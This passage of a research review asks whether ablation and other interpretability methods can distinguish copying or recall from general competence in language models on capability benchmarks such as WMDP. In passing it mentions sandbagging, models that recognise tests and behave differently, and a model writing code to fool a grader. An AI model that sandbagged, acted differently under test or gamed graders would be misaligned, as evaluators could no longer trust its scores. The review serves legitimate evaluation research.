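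The researchers looked for attention heads that, on familiar strings, distinguished positions where more brackets had closed than opened from all other positions. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on new strings. Of the models that mostly followed the rule on new strings, 68% had such a head.

For a fairer test, they predicted the behaviour of models they had held out. Predictions based on the presence of the head scored 0.85, on the same scale as before, where 0.5 is chance. Predictions based only on the models' training settings scored 0.95, since depth and regularization strongly influenced which rule a model learned. But when the held-out models had a combination of settings that the predictor had never seen, the head was the better predictor, scoring 0.73 against 0.54 for the training settings.

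The method also worked, though less well, on 79 models that turn English statements into questions. Some of these models move the main verb's auxiliary to the front ("does" in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance"), and others move the first auxiliary ("doesn't"). Of the models with the relevant attention head, 76% mostly moved the main verb's auxiliary, which is the correct rule, on new sentences. The published figures imply that about two-thirds of all 79 models did, so knowing that a model had the head improved only modestly on guessing that every model would.

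### When ablation and prediction disagree

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues then disrupted the heads by making them spread their attention evenly. Models with one type of head got worse at applying the nesting rule. Models with the other type got better at it, even though those heads predicted use of the rule just as well. In the question-forming models, disrupting the predictive heads changed accuracy on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average. So a head can reliably predict how a model will generalize without helping it generalize that way.

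The same experiment shows a weakness in testing an ablated model on the benchmark's own questions. Disrupting attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on new strings, and the two effects were weakly correlated (0.24). The researchers suspect that backup components compensate on familiar inputs but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones. If the same is true of large models, an ablation that leaves a WMDP score unchanged could still remove something the model needs for new problems in biology.

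That condition would be hard to meet for a frontier model. The bracket models had at most about 150,000 parameters, and the predictions relied on training many of them on a task with a few known rules. Nobody can train 270 versions of a frontier model to learn which of its attention patterns predict competence, and the researchers expect individual heads to be less informative in larger models.

### Grading the mechanism in a database task

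Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, propose that evaluations include a check on the mechanism. They trained two copies of a 33-million-parameter model to turn English requests into database queries. A request might be "Pull up url from safekeeping copy", where the table is called "backup" and the column is called "website". The correct query uses the names in the database's schema, which describes its tables and columns. They gave the schema to only one of the copies during training.

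The two copies looked similar on one measure, the share of table and column names they got right on new requests. This was 93.5% for the copy trained without a schema and 99.1% for the copy trained with one. The copy trained without a schema must have learned which names usually go with which words.

To test whether each model used the schema, the researchers took 100 pairs of prompts that differed in one word of the schema. A model had to meet three conditions to pass on a pair. Changing the word had to shift the model's preference between two answers by at least 0.4 logits. Patching the residual stream at that word in a single layer had to recover at least 90% of the shift. The layer that worked best across all pairs also had to work for that pair. The model trained with schemas passed on 76 pairs and the other on 59. The gap stayed at 10–20 points when the researchers varied the thresholds.

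Habibi and colleagues conclude that their test distinguishes the models better than accuracy does, but ordinary tests distinguished them too.

| Schema in training | Schema in test | Whole query correct | Names correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 72.1% | 93.5% |
| No | Yes | 10.4% | 83.6% |
| Yes | No | 0.0% | 40.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 94.0% | 99.1% |

The models differed by 22 points in the share of completely correct queries and by 17 points in pass rate. Withholding the schema reduced the schema-trained model from 94% of queries correct to none. This result is more revealing because it is direct evidence that the model depended on the schema.

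The 59% pass rate of a model that never saw a schema in training is also odd, because the test is meant to detect schema use. This may be partly because the patching requirement is easy to meet. The two prompts in a pair differ in only one word, so restoring that word's internal state in an early enough layer restores almost everything that distinguishes the two runs. In the schema-trained model, the first three layers accounted for 89% of the passes. The requirement to shift the preference is also weak, since an unfamiliar word could disturb the answer without the model looking anything up.

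The researchers limit their proposal to tasks with a well-defined intended algorithm, such as looking up a name in a schema, and exclude open-ended tasks. This limit would rule out much of what dangerous-capability benchmarks cover. Reading an address from a network record has one obvious procedure, but a troubleshooting question in biology may have several good ones. The researchers also think the thresholds need calibrating on tasks whose mechanism is already known.

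### Predicting the effect of an edited prompt

Tools that describe a model's internal states might help where nobody knows the right algorithm in advance. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. Their system, CHIVE, looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses and then edits the prompt to find the cause. It samples 30 responses to each prompt. For each behaviour, an AI investigator tries 5 to 15 edits and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

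In one case, a Gemma model made a coding error in a function with misleadingly named parameters. If the names caused the error, renaming the parameters should prevent it, and CHIVE can test this. Because another model wrote the explanations, the researchers don't treat them as reliable and base their evaluation only on the measured effects of the edits.

They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given edit would change a behaviour. In one condition, it saw only the transcript. In the others, it could also make five calls to a tool that reads the target model's activations. The tools were an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations), a natural-language autoencoder (which describes activations in words), and a sparse autoencoder (which breaks activations down into separate features). Claude predicted no better with any of the tools than with the transcript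 alone. The result held for two target models and three families of predictor.

The tools sometimes helped. For the coding error, the natural-language autoencoder's output described the model as probably generating a random integer between a minimum and a maximum, which pointed to the parameter names. In other cases, the tool missed the relevant information or misled the predictor. The outputs usually described both the prompt feature and the behaviour, which the transcript already showed, but almost never described one as causing the other.

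Karvonen and colleagues caution against reading too much into this result, because most of the behaviours were simple and the tools may work better on sophisticated ones, such as a model writing code to fool a grader. Anthropic also uses these tools mainly where it cannot check the answer by sampling the model again. Still, the researchers consider causal claims based on the tools' output only suggestive, and recommend testing them by changing the prompt or the activations. The tools in this study only read activations, so the negative result doesn't apply to ablation or patching.

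Training Qwen models on the measured outcomes of edits made them considerably better at predicting how edits would change their own behaviour, including in a setting with planted hints that the training had not covered. A model might therefore learn to predict when its answers will change, but such predictions don't identify the mechanism behind those answers.

### Variants of olympiad problems

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf et al., 2026) proposes a competition that comes closer to testing general competence. Participants receive a difficult mathematics problem, a model that solves it, and access to the model's internals. They must predict whether the model will also solve systematic variants of the problem. Mathematicians generate the variants by writing each solution as a short program. In one geometry problem, the program takes new side lengths for a triangle and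 computes the new answer. Half of the problems have never appeared on the internet.

The organizers tried two simple baselines on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, where guessing would score 50%. A probe on the model's state at the end of the problem reached 58.4% (±7.5), which is hard to distinguish from chance. A classifier based on the model's confidence during its written reasoning reached 69.2% (±10.1). The sample was small, and the baselines are starting points for the competitors rather than serious attempts.

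Solving the variants would show that the model had not just memorized a final answer. It could still have memorized a method and applied it to new numbers, but that is more than narrow retrieval.

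## From an ablation result to a claim about general competence

An ablation experiment measures a model's scores with and without some part of it. Drawing a conclusion about the model's general competence from those scores requires further premises, which researchers often leave unstated.

The first starts from a score that collapses when the researcher removes a model's copying heads:

1. The heads copy text from the prompt and do nothing else that the questions need.
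2. When a question makes the model copy something, copying is all the model has to do.
3. The questions are alike, so the fall in the overall score applies to every kind.
4. The model would use the same method on other tests.
5. Therefore, the model's success was narrow retrieval.

The second starts from a score that survives the same ablation:

1. The heads were the only components that could copy an answer from the prompt.
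2. Nothing else took over their work.
3. A model that isn't copying must be using a computation that would work on new problems.
4. The computation also works on other tasks, and the finding holds for other models.
5. Therefore, the model is generally competent.

In both cases, the conclusion more or less follows if the premises are true. But every premise can fail.

### If the score collapses

If the heads only copy, the model's other abilities should survive their removal. In Llama 3.1 8B, a few heads in the first layers are essential to several unrelated tasks. If a list of copying heads included one of these, ablating the list would make the score collapse through general damage to the model rather than the loss of copying. Random controls may not expose this problem, because a random draw will seldom include such a head. A better check is a second set of questions that use the same documents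 and answer format but have answers the model cannot simply copy. If the score on those questions holds up, the ablation has not broken the model's general ability to read or answer.

The model can answer by copying alone only if the prompt states the answer. Suppose a document says the walk from a station to the lower hut takes 40 minutes, and the walk from there to the upper hut takes another 90. If the question asks how long the whole walk takes, the model must retrieve both figures and add them. The researcher should therefore sort the questions beforehand by whether the document states the answer, and draw the conclusion only for those where it does.

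Even for those questions, the result can't show that retrieval is all the model can do. A model asked for the second leg reads off "90 minutes", but so would a person who can add, because the question gives no reason to do anything else.

The assumption that the questions are alike fails when a benchmark mixes questions that the model answers in different ways. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, show how easily this goes unnoticed. They studied circuits, which are sets of connected components that can reproduce a model's behaviour on a task when the researcher ablates everything else. They measured how well a circuit $C$ does this by its faithfulness:

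$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one, $G$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with the circuit ablated too. A circuit that matches the full model scores 1.

In one experiment, researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct an equal mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. A standard search returned a single circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, but this circuit combined two mechanisms. A circuit found with addition alone had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the boxes, and one found with the boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, and 55% only in the box circuit.

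Their remedy is to first group the questions by which connections contribute most to each answer, and then look for a circuit. They treat the groups as hypotheses to be tested. If the evaluator already knows which questions state the answer, it is simpler to split them on that basis.

The last premise, that the model would use the same method in other cases, has to be tested on those cases. A model may read off a walking time when the document states it and add up the times for each leg when it doesn't. The evaluator can delete the stated answers from the documents, keep the facts needed to work them out, and retest the intact model. If it still answers correctly, it did not need to copy those answers.

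### If the score survives

A score that survives ablation is evidence of general competence only if the researcher has removed every route by which the model could copy the answer. The box questions show why this is hard, since finding an object in a list resembles finding a fact in a document. In Qwen2.5-7B Instruct, Rai and colleagues found a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about the first object in the list but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A researcher who looked for copying heads using answers near the start of a document might therefore miss the heads that copy answers from further down.

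Other tasks gave similar results to the box task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task in three models, varying the wording, complexity or subject matter. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, which could mean that one mechanism includes the other. In the remaining seven, neither did. For simple repetition of a sequence, the circuits transferred both ways in all nine pairs. So heads found with repeated random tokens may be a reliable guide to how a model repeats a sequence but a poor guide to how it reads a document.

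A control task that the model can do only by copying should use the benchmark's own documents, with answers at many positions and in several wordings. If the ablated model still scores well above chance on this task, the ablation has left some of its copying ability intact.

The same control helps check that no other component took over the copying, since backup components can hide the effect of an ablation (self-repair). If the test shows that copying has stopped, it doesn't matter which heads do it. A backup might still work on the benchmark questions but not on the control questions, so the two sets should be as similar as possible. If copying persists, the next step is to look for the backups and ablate them along with the original heads.

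A model that isn't copying an answer isn't necessarily computing it, because it could also be recalling stored facts or using clues in the wording. Copying heads may have little to do with either. Some biology tests offer even simpler clues. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), models can solve some genetic-sequence benchmarks using basic statistics, such as the length of a sequence or how often each chemical letter occurs. The same test may then be meaningful for one model and trivial pattern-matching for another. To exclude stored facts, the evaluator can invent the facts in the documents. Showing the model only the answer options, without the question or the document, can catch clues in the wording.

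Finally, a computation may work only on the kind of question the researcher tested. A model that adds walking times may be unable to plan a route around a closed path. Even with internal evidence, the evaluator has to test the intact model on each new kind of problem, because Quirke found heads that passed tests of necessity, decodability and repair but failed to transfer to a different computation. The evaluator also has to repeat the ablation before extending the claim about mechanism to another model.

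### A test with two kinds of question

An invented test shows how ablation results can support a modest conclusion. It has 400 four-option multiple-choice questions about walks in fictional mountains. For 200 of them, the document states the answer, such as the 90 minutes between the two huts. For the other 200, the model must combine two stated facts to work out the answer, such as the 130 minutes from the station to the upper hut. The researcher removes a group of copying heads and, separately as a control, the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

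| Questions | Intact | Copying heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer stated (200) | 90% | 30% | 88% |
| Two facts combined (200) | 70% | 66% | 69% |
| All (400) | 80% | 48% | 78.5% |

The upper rows show that removing the heads eliminated 120 of the model's 180 correct answers on the first kind of question, but only eight of its 140 on the second. The bottom row averages these results into a drop of 32 points, which doesn't describe either kind. Someone who saw only that row, with its large drop and clean control, might conclude that the model mostly copies.

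The second row also makes general damage an unlikely explanation for the drop in the first row. Both kinds of question use the same documents and the same answer letters, so a model that could no longer read a document or name an option should have failed both.

The model can still combine two facts from a document without its copying heads, so it must be getting the figures from the document some other way. This is plausible because Feucht and colleagues found that models have separate heads for copying exact tokens and for carrying meanings. The result therefore shows that answering questions that combine two facts hardly depends on the removed heads, but it does not show that answering them involves no retrieval.

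It doesn't show that the dependence is exactly zero either. The eight lost answers are a net figure. If the ablation spoiled 20 answers and corrected 12, for example, the 95% interval for the drop runs from about −1.5 to 9.5 points, so a small dependence remains possible.

The best evidence of competence is that the intact model scored 70% on questions whose answers appear nowhere in the document. The ablation also shows that the removed heads contributed little to this score. The model might still have used a shortcut. For instance, if the three wrong options were all figures from the document, it could have picked the only unfamiliar number without doing any addition. The evaluator can prevent this by including wrong totals among the options.

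If the evaluator ruled out such shortcuts, the results would support the claim that this model can combine two stated facts of this kind without relying much on these heads. That is competence on a narrow class of problems, which is much less than the ability to plan a laboratory procedure or a cyber attack. The test can't measure how well this competence predicts that ability.

### When both scores collapse

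A variant of this example changes one result. With the copying heads removed, the model scores 28% on questions that combine two facts. Its score on a separate four-option reasoning test without documents also drops from 75% to 50%, while removing random heads leaves that score at 74%.

It is tempting to read this as strong evidence of retrieval, since both kinds of question now fail. But imagine two models that both scored 70% on the combined questions before the ablation. One adds the two figures. The other finds all the figures in the document and picks the option that isn't among them. Both need to read the document, so both could score 28% afterwards. In terms of odds,

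$$\frac{P(\text{adds} \mid \text{result})}{P(\text{shortcut} \mid \text{result})} = \frac{P(\text{adds})}{P(\text{shortcut})} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{adds})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{shortcut})}$$

If the result is about equally likely for both models, the last fraction is close to 1 and the odds stay where they were.

The random controls show that these heads matter more than others, but not whether they matter for copying, reasoning or both.

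Subtracting the general damage doesn't work either, because it assumes the two kinds of damage add up. The combined questions lost 42 points and the reasoning test lost 25, so subtraction would attribute the remaining 17 points to copying. But after the usual correction for guessing, the model's success rate on the reasoning test halved, from 0.67 to 0.33. If each combined question needs two such reasoning steps, and each step is now half as likely to succeed, the corrected rate falls from 0.60 to 0.15. The model would then score about 36% even with its copying intact, so most of the drop from 70% to 28% could come from damaged reasoning.

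So the ablation supports neither conclusion. If the evaluator has ruled out shortcuts, the original 70% score is still evidence that the model can combine facts, because disabling part of the model afterwards doesn't change what the intact model did.

A gentler ablation, with fewer heads or with mean outputs instead of zeros, might separate copying from reasoning, but patching could be more informative. The document with legs of 40 and 90 minutes has a correct total of 130, and another with legs of 55 and 70 minutes has a correct total of 125. The researcher runs the model on the first document and replaces only the outputs that carry the second leg with those from the other run. If later layers add whatever figures they receive, the answer should become 40 + 70 = 110 minutes. Neither document contains that number, and neither unmodified run should produce it, so copying a total can't explain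 it. To rule out elimination, the options must include other plausible totals. A failed patch would tell us much less, because the model might store the figure in several places.

### What lets a finding carry over

The arguments so far concern one model and one set of questions. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi and colleagues use the theory of causal inference to explain when a finding should hold more widely. They start from Pearl's three levels of causal question. The lowest level covers whether two things go together, the middle level covers what happens on average after an intervention, and the highest covers what would have happened in a particular case if someone had intervened. Evidence at one level isn't enough by itself to answer a question at a higher level.

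An ablation on a benchmark belongs to the middle level. The claim "this is the mechanism the model uses" goes further, because it implies that those components are necessary for a given answer and that no other set would produce it. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. They think this reflects loose terminology more than unreliable findings.

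Their strict line between the middle and highest levels may be less of an obstacle in a language model, where researchers can determine what an ablation does to a particular answer by rerunning the prompt. But as Joshi and colleagues point out, a claim that the model needs the head also depends on what the researcher holds fixed, such as whether later components are allowed to respond to the ablation.

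To decide whether an effect carries over to a new setting, they turn to transportability, a theory that Pearl and the computer scientist Elias Bareinboim developed. In a simple case, the researcher measures the effect separately for each type of question and reweights the results. If $\Delta_z$ is the drop for type $z$ in the original test and $P^*(z)$ is that type's share of a new test, the predicted drop is

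$$\Delta^* = \sum_z P^*(z)\, \Delta_z$$

In the invented test, scores dropped 60 points on stated-answer questions and 4 points on combined-fact questions. A new benchmark with 350 stated-answer questions and 50 combined-fact questions should therefore show a drop of 53 points. With the proportions reversed, the drop should be 11 points. The overall drop can thus vary widely with the mix of questions, even when the model and the ablation are the same.

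The formula works only if the drop for each type is the same in both tests. It would fail if the new documents were much longer and the model used other heads to search them. It also can't predict the result for a type of question missing from the original test, such as one that requires five facts. Joshi and colleagues offer transportability as a research direction, and acknowledge that most interpretability researchers have not adopted these tools. Nobody yet knows how well such predictions would work for benchmark ablations.

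Applying a finding to another model is harder because that model may use different components for the same type of question. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) cites evidence that similar algorithms recur in models of different sizes, but in different components. A list of heads may therefore be useless in a second model even if the general explanation is right.

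*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) suggests that some kinds of explanation generalize across models better than others. It compares models' internal representations using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. The average was 0.875 before the layers where the models' answers become fixed and 0.274 after them. The paper concludes that findings about how models process their input, including induction heads and factual recall, should carry over between models, while findings about reasoning in late layers probably won't. If so, an explanation of copying would be easier to generalize than an explanation of competence. But the paper also notes that models with similar representations may not use them in the same way.

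It also found that intervening on a single head changed at most 43–63% of answers in models where every head has its own attention machinery, but 20% in models where groups of heads share part of it. Most older research is on the first kind, while many newer models are the second. Llama 3.2 3B has the shared design, but Bair and colleagues still reduced its WMDP scores to chance by removing one head, so this isn't a general rule.

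### Interpretation as a form of evaluation

A benchmark score may not show how a model reached its answers. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues therefore argue that evaluation should include explaining the model's method. They think interpretability could distinguish a sound method from a brittle shortcut that gives the same answers, if its claims met three standards. The claims should be falsifiable by experiment, reproducible across repeated analyses and small changes to the input, and able to predict what the model will do on new inputs.

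Their main example is a neuron in a translation model that makes the Spanish word for "the" masculine. In the training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might therefore respond to doctors, which would be a bias, or to men, which would not. Ablating it on similar sentences can't distinguish these explanations, because both predict the same result. The researcher needs a sentence for which they predict different results, such as one about a man who isn't a doctor.

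Copying heads raise the same problem when the document contains the answer to every question. The hypothesis that these heads copy answers then predicts the same drop in score after ablation as the hypothesis that they fetch whatever the model needs. The predictions differ when some questions require the model to combine facts.

Lee and colleagues also give a reason to look beyond the wording of a test. In natural language inference, a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers found that models could often guess the answer from only one of the two sentences, but later work showed that models trained on both sentences do not necessarily use that shortcut when they see both. Similarly, if a model can answer WMDP's shortcut questions from the options alone, this doesn't prove that it ignores the question text when it sees both. An intervention on the model could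 help determine whether it does.

Lee and colleagues assess sparse autoencoders, concept bottleneck models (which must base their decisions on concepts that people choose), attention maps and probes, and conclude that none meets all three of these standards. Their table does not include ablation. They regard causal methods as generally easier to falsify than the alternatives, but object that an intervention often affects several behaviours at once, works inconsistently on similar inputs and fits more than one explanation.

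### Would new problems answer the question more cheaply?

The obvious way to test general competence is to give the model new problems. If an evaluator writes 200 questions about invented walks, with no answer in the document and no clues in the options, a high score is direct evidence of competence because the model could not have copied or memorized the answers. This test also works on closed models and takes 200 runs. Ablating each of the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B in turn on the same questions would take 204,800 runs, not counting controls. Faster search methods need fewer runs than that, but still more than 200.

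Some interpretability researchers would accept much of this reply. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes behavioural tests as fast, inexpensive and scalable, and internal analysis as a complement to them. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has adopted what it calls a pragmatic approach, choosing projects by their measurable usefulness and using model internals where standard techniques fail. The team considers interpretability good for qualitative insights but weak on completeness and precision. It would rather gather evidence about one suspicious incident than try to prove that a model is safe in general. By that standard, ablation can reasonably aim to show that a particular set of answers depended on copying, but not to certify general competence.

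Two fair objections do not count against using new problems to test competence. Joshi and colleagues object that success on a convenient test means little unless the test rules out other explanations that would also pass it but fail on the real target. Well-designed new problems do rule out the relevant alternatives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) holds that a claim such as "this component implements this step" needs causal evidence, however useful the explanation may be, but concluding that a model can solve new problems makes no claim about its components.

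New problems soon stop being new, and Barez and colleagues cite evidence that even a single copy of a benchmark in the training data can inflate a score. Writing new questions about dangerous capabilities takes experts, who must avoid creating harmful instructions. An evaluator also has to decide what counts as new, since a model may apply a memorized method to different numbers.

Barez and colleagues consider behavioural tests insufficient for several purposes. One is verifying that a model lacks a capability, since a model may fail a test it could have passed. Another is detecting a model that recognizes a test and behaves differently. Ablation doesn't automatically solve either problem. Backup components make it hard to prove that a capability is absent, and researchers usually run the ablated model on test questions too, which it may also recognize. But an intervention that restores hidden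 performance can expose a misleadingly low score, as Niyigaba and colleagues' experiments on sandbagging showed.

It therefore makes sense to start with new problems and use ablation for questions they leave open. If a model fails the new problems after doing well on the old benchmark, an evaluator may want to know whether it had copied or recalled answers, or used clues in the wording. If it passes, a developer may want to know whether its method depends on some feature that all the test questions share.

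### Closed weights, long runs and outside tools

Outside researchers cannot run an ablation on a closed model. They could study an open model instead, but they would then have to show that the finding carries over to the closed one without repeating the ablation there. A developer can run the experiment on its own models but may not publish the result, so a lack of published results doesn't show that nobody has tried.

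Model size is another obstacle. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* reports that most work on finding circuits involves models of around 8 billion parameters or fewer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) states that circuit analysis doesn't scale to models with hundreds of billions of parameters. That probably overstates the problem for simple ablation, since switching off a chosen group of heads takes about as much compute as running the model normally. Searching a large model for the right group and its backups takes much more. Niyigaba and colleagues ablated heads in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on WMDP, though to study sandbagging rather than copying.

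Ablation results are also harder to interpret on long agent tasks. According to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), most successful explanations of model behaviour come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. An agent's input isn't fixed, because each command affects what the agent reads next. Suppose an ablation makes a model search the wrong folder at step 3. By step 10, the intact and ablated models are reading different files, so a difference in their behaviour may have nothing to do with what the ablated heads would have done at step 10.

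Reasoning models have a similar problem even without tools, because each word they write becomes part of the input for the next. The Google DeepMind team points out that models choose these words partly at random, so rerunning the reasoning can produce completely different text. If a researcher edits the text instead, the model has to continue from something it would not have written.

The team suggests finding the steps that matter most and then studying those with standard tools. The researcher cuts the model's reasoning off just before a sentence $s_j$, lets it continue many times, and counts how often it reaches the right answer. Then the researcher does the same from just after the sentence. The importance of the sentence is the difference:

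$$I_j = P(\text{correct} \mid s_1, \ldots, s_j) - P(\text{correct} \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{j-1})$$

If 40 of 100 attempts succeed without the sentence and 60 of 100 with it, the sentence's importance is 0.20, with a standard error of about 0.07. The researcher could then ablate copying heads only at that point. In a simulated cyber attack, the researcher could use the same method to find the command after which success becomes much more likely.

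That would take a lot of compute for the longest tasks. A run on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network may use up to 100 million tokens, so measuring the importance of one step with 200 continuations could take up to 20 billion. The method also finds steps that matter for success, and some of these, such as entering a stolen password, may not require competence.

Tools make the distinction between retrieval and competence less clear. A model with a calculator can send it the two walking times and report the total. No ablation will find the addition inside the model, because the calculator did it. The model decided to add and chose the figures. With a search engine, it might instead find the total on a web page. An evaluator who wants to know what an attacker could achieve should test the model with its tools, since an attacker would have them too. To explain how the model contributes,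 the evaluator can compare the intact and ablated models' next actions on the same record, including the tools' output. That comparison can't show whether the ablated model would have recovered from a mistake later in the run.
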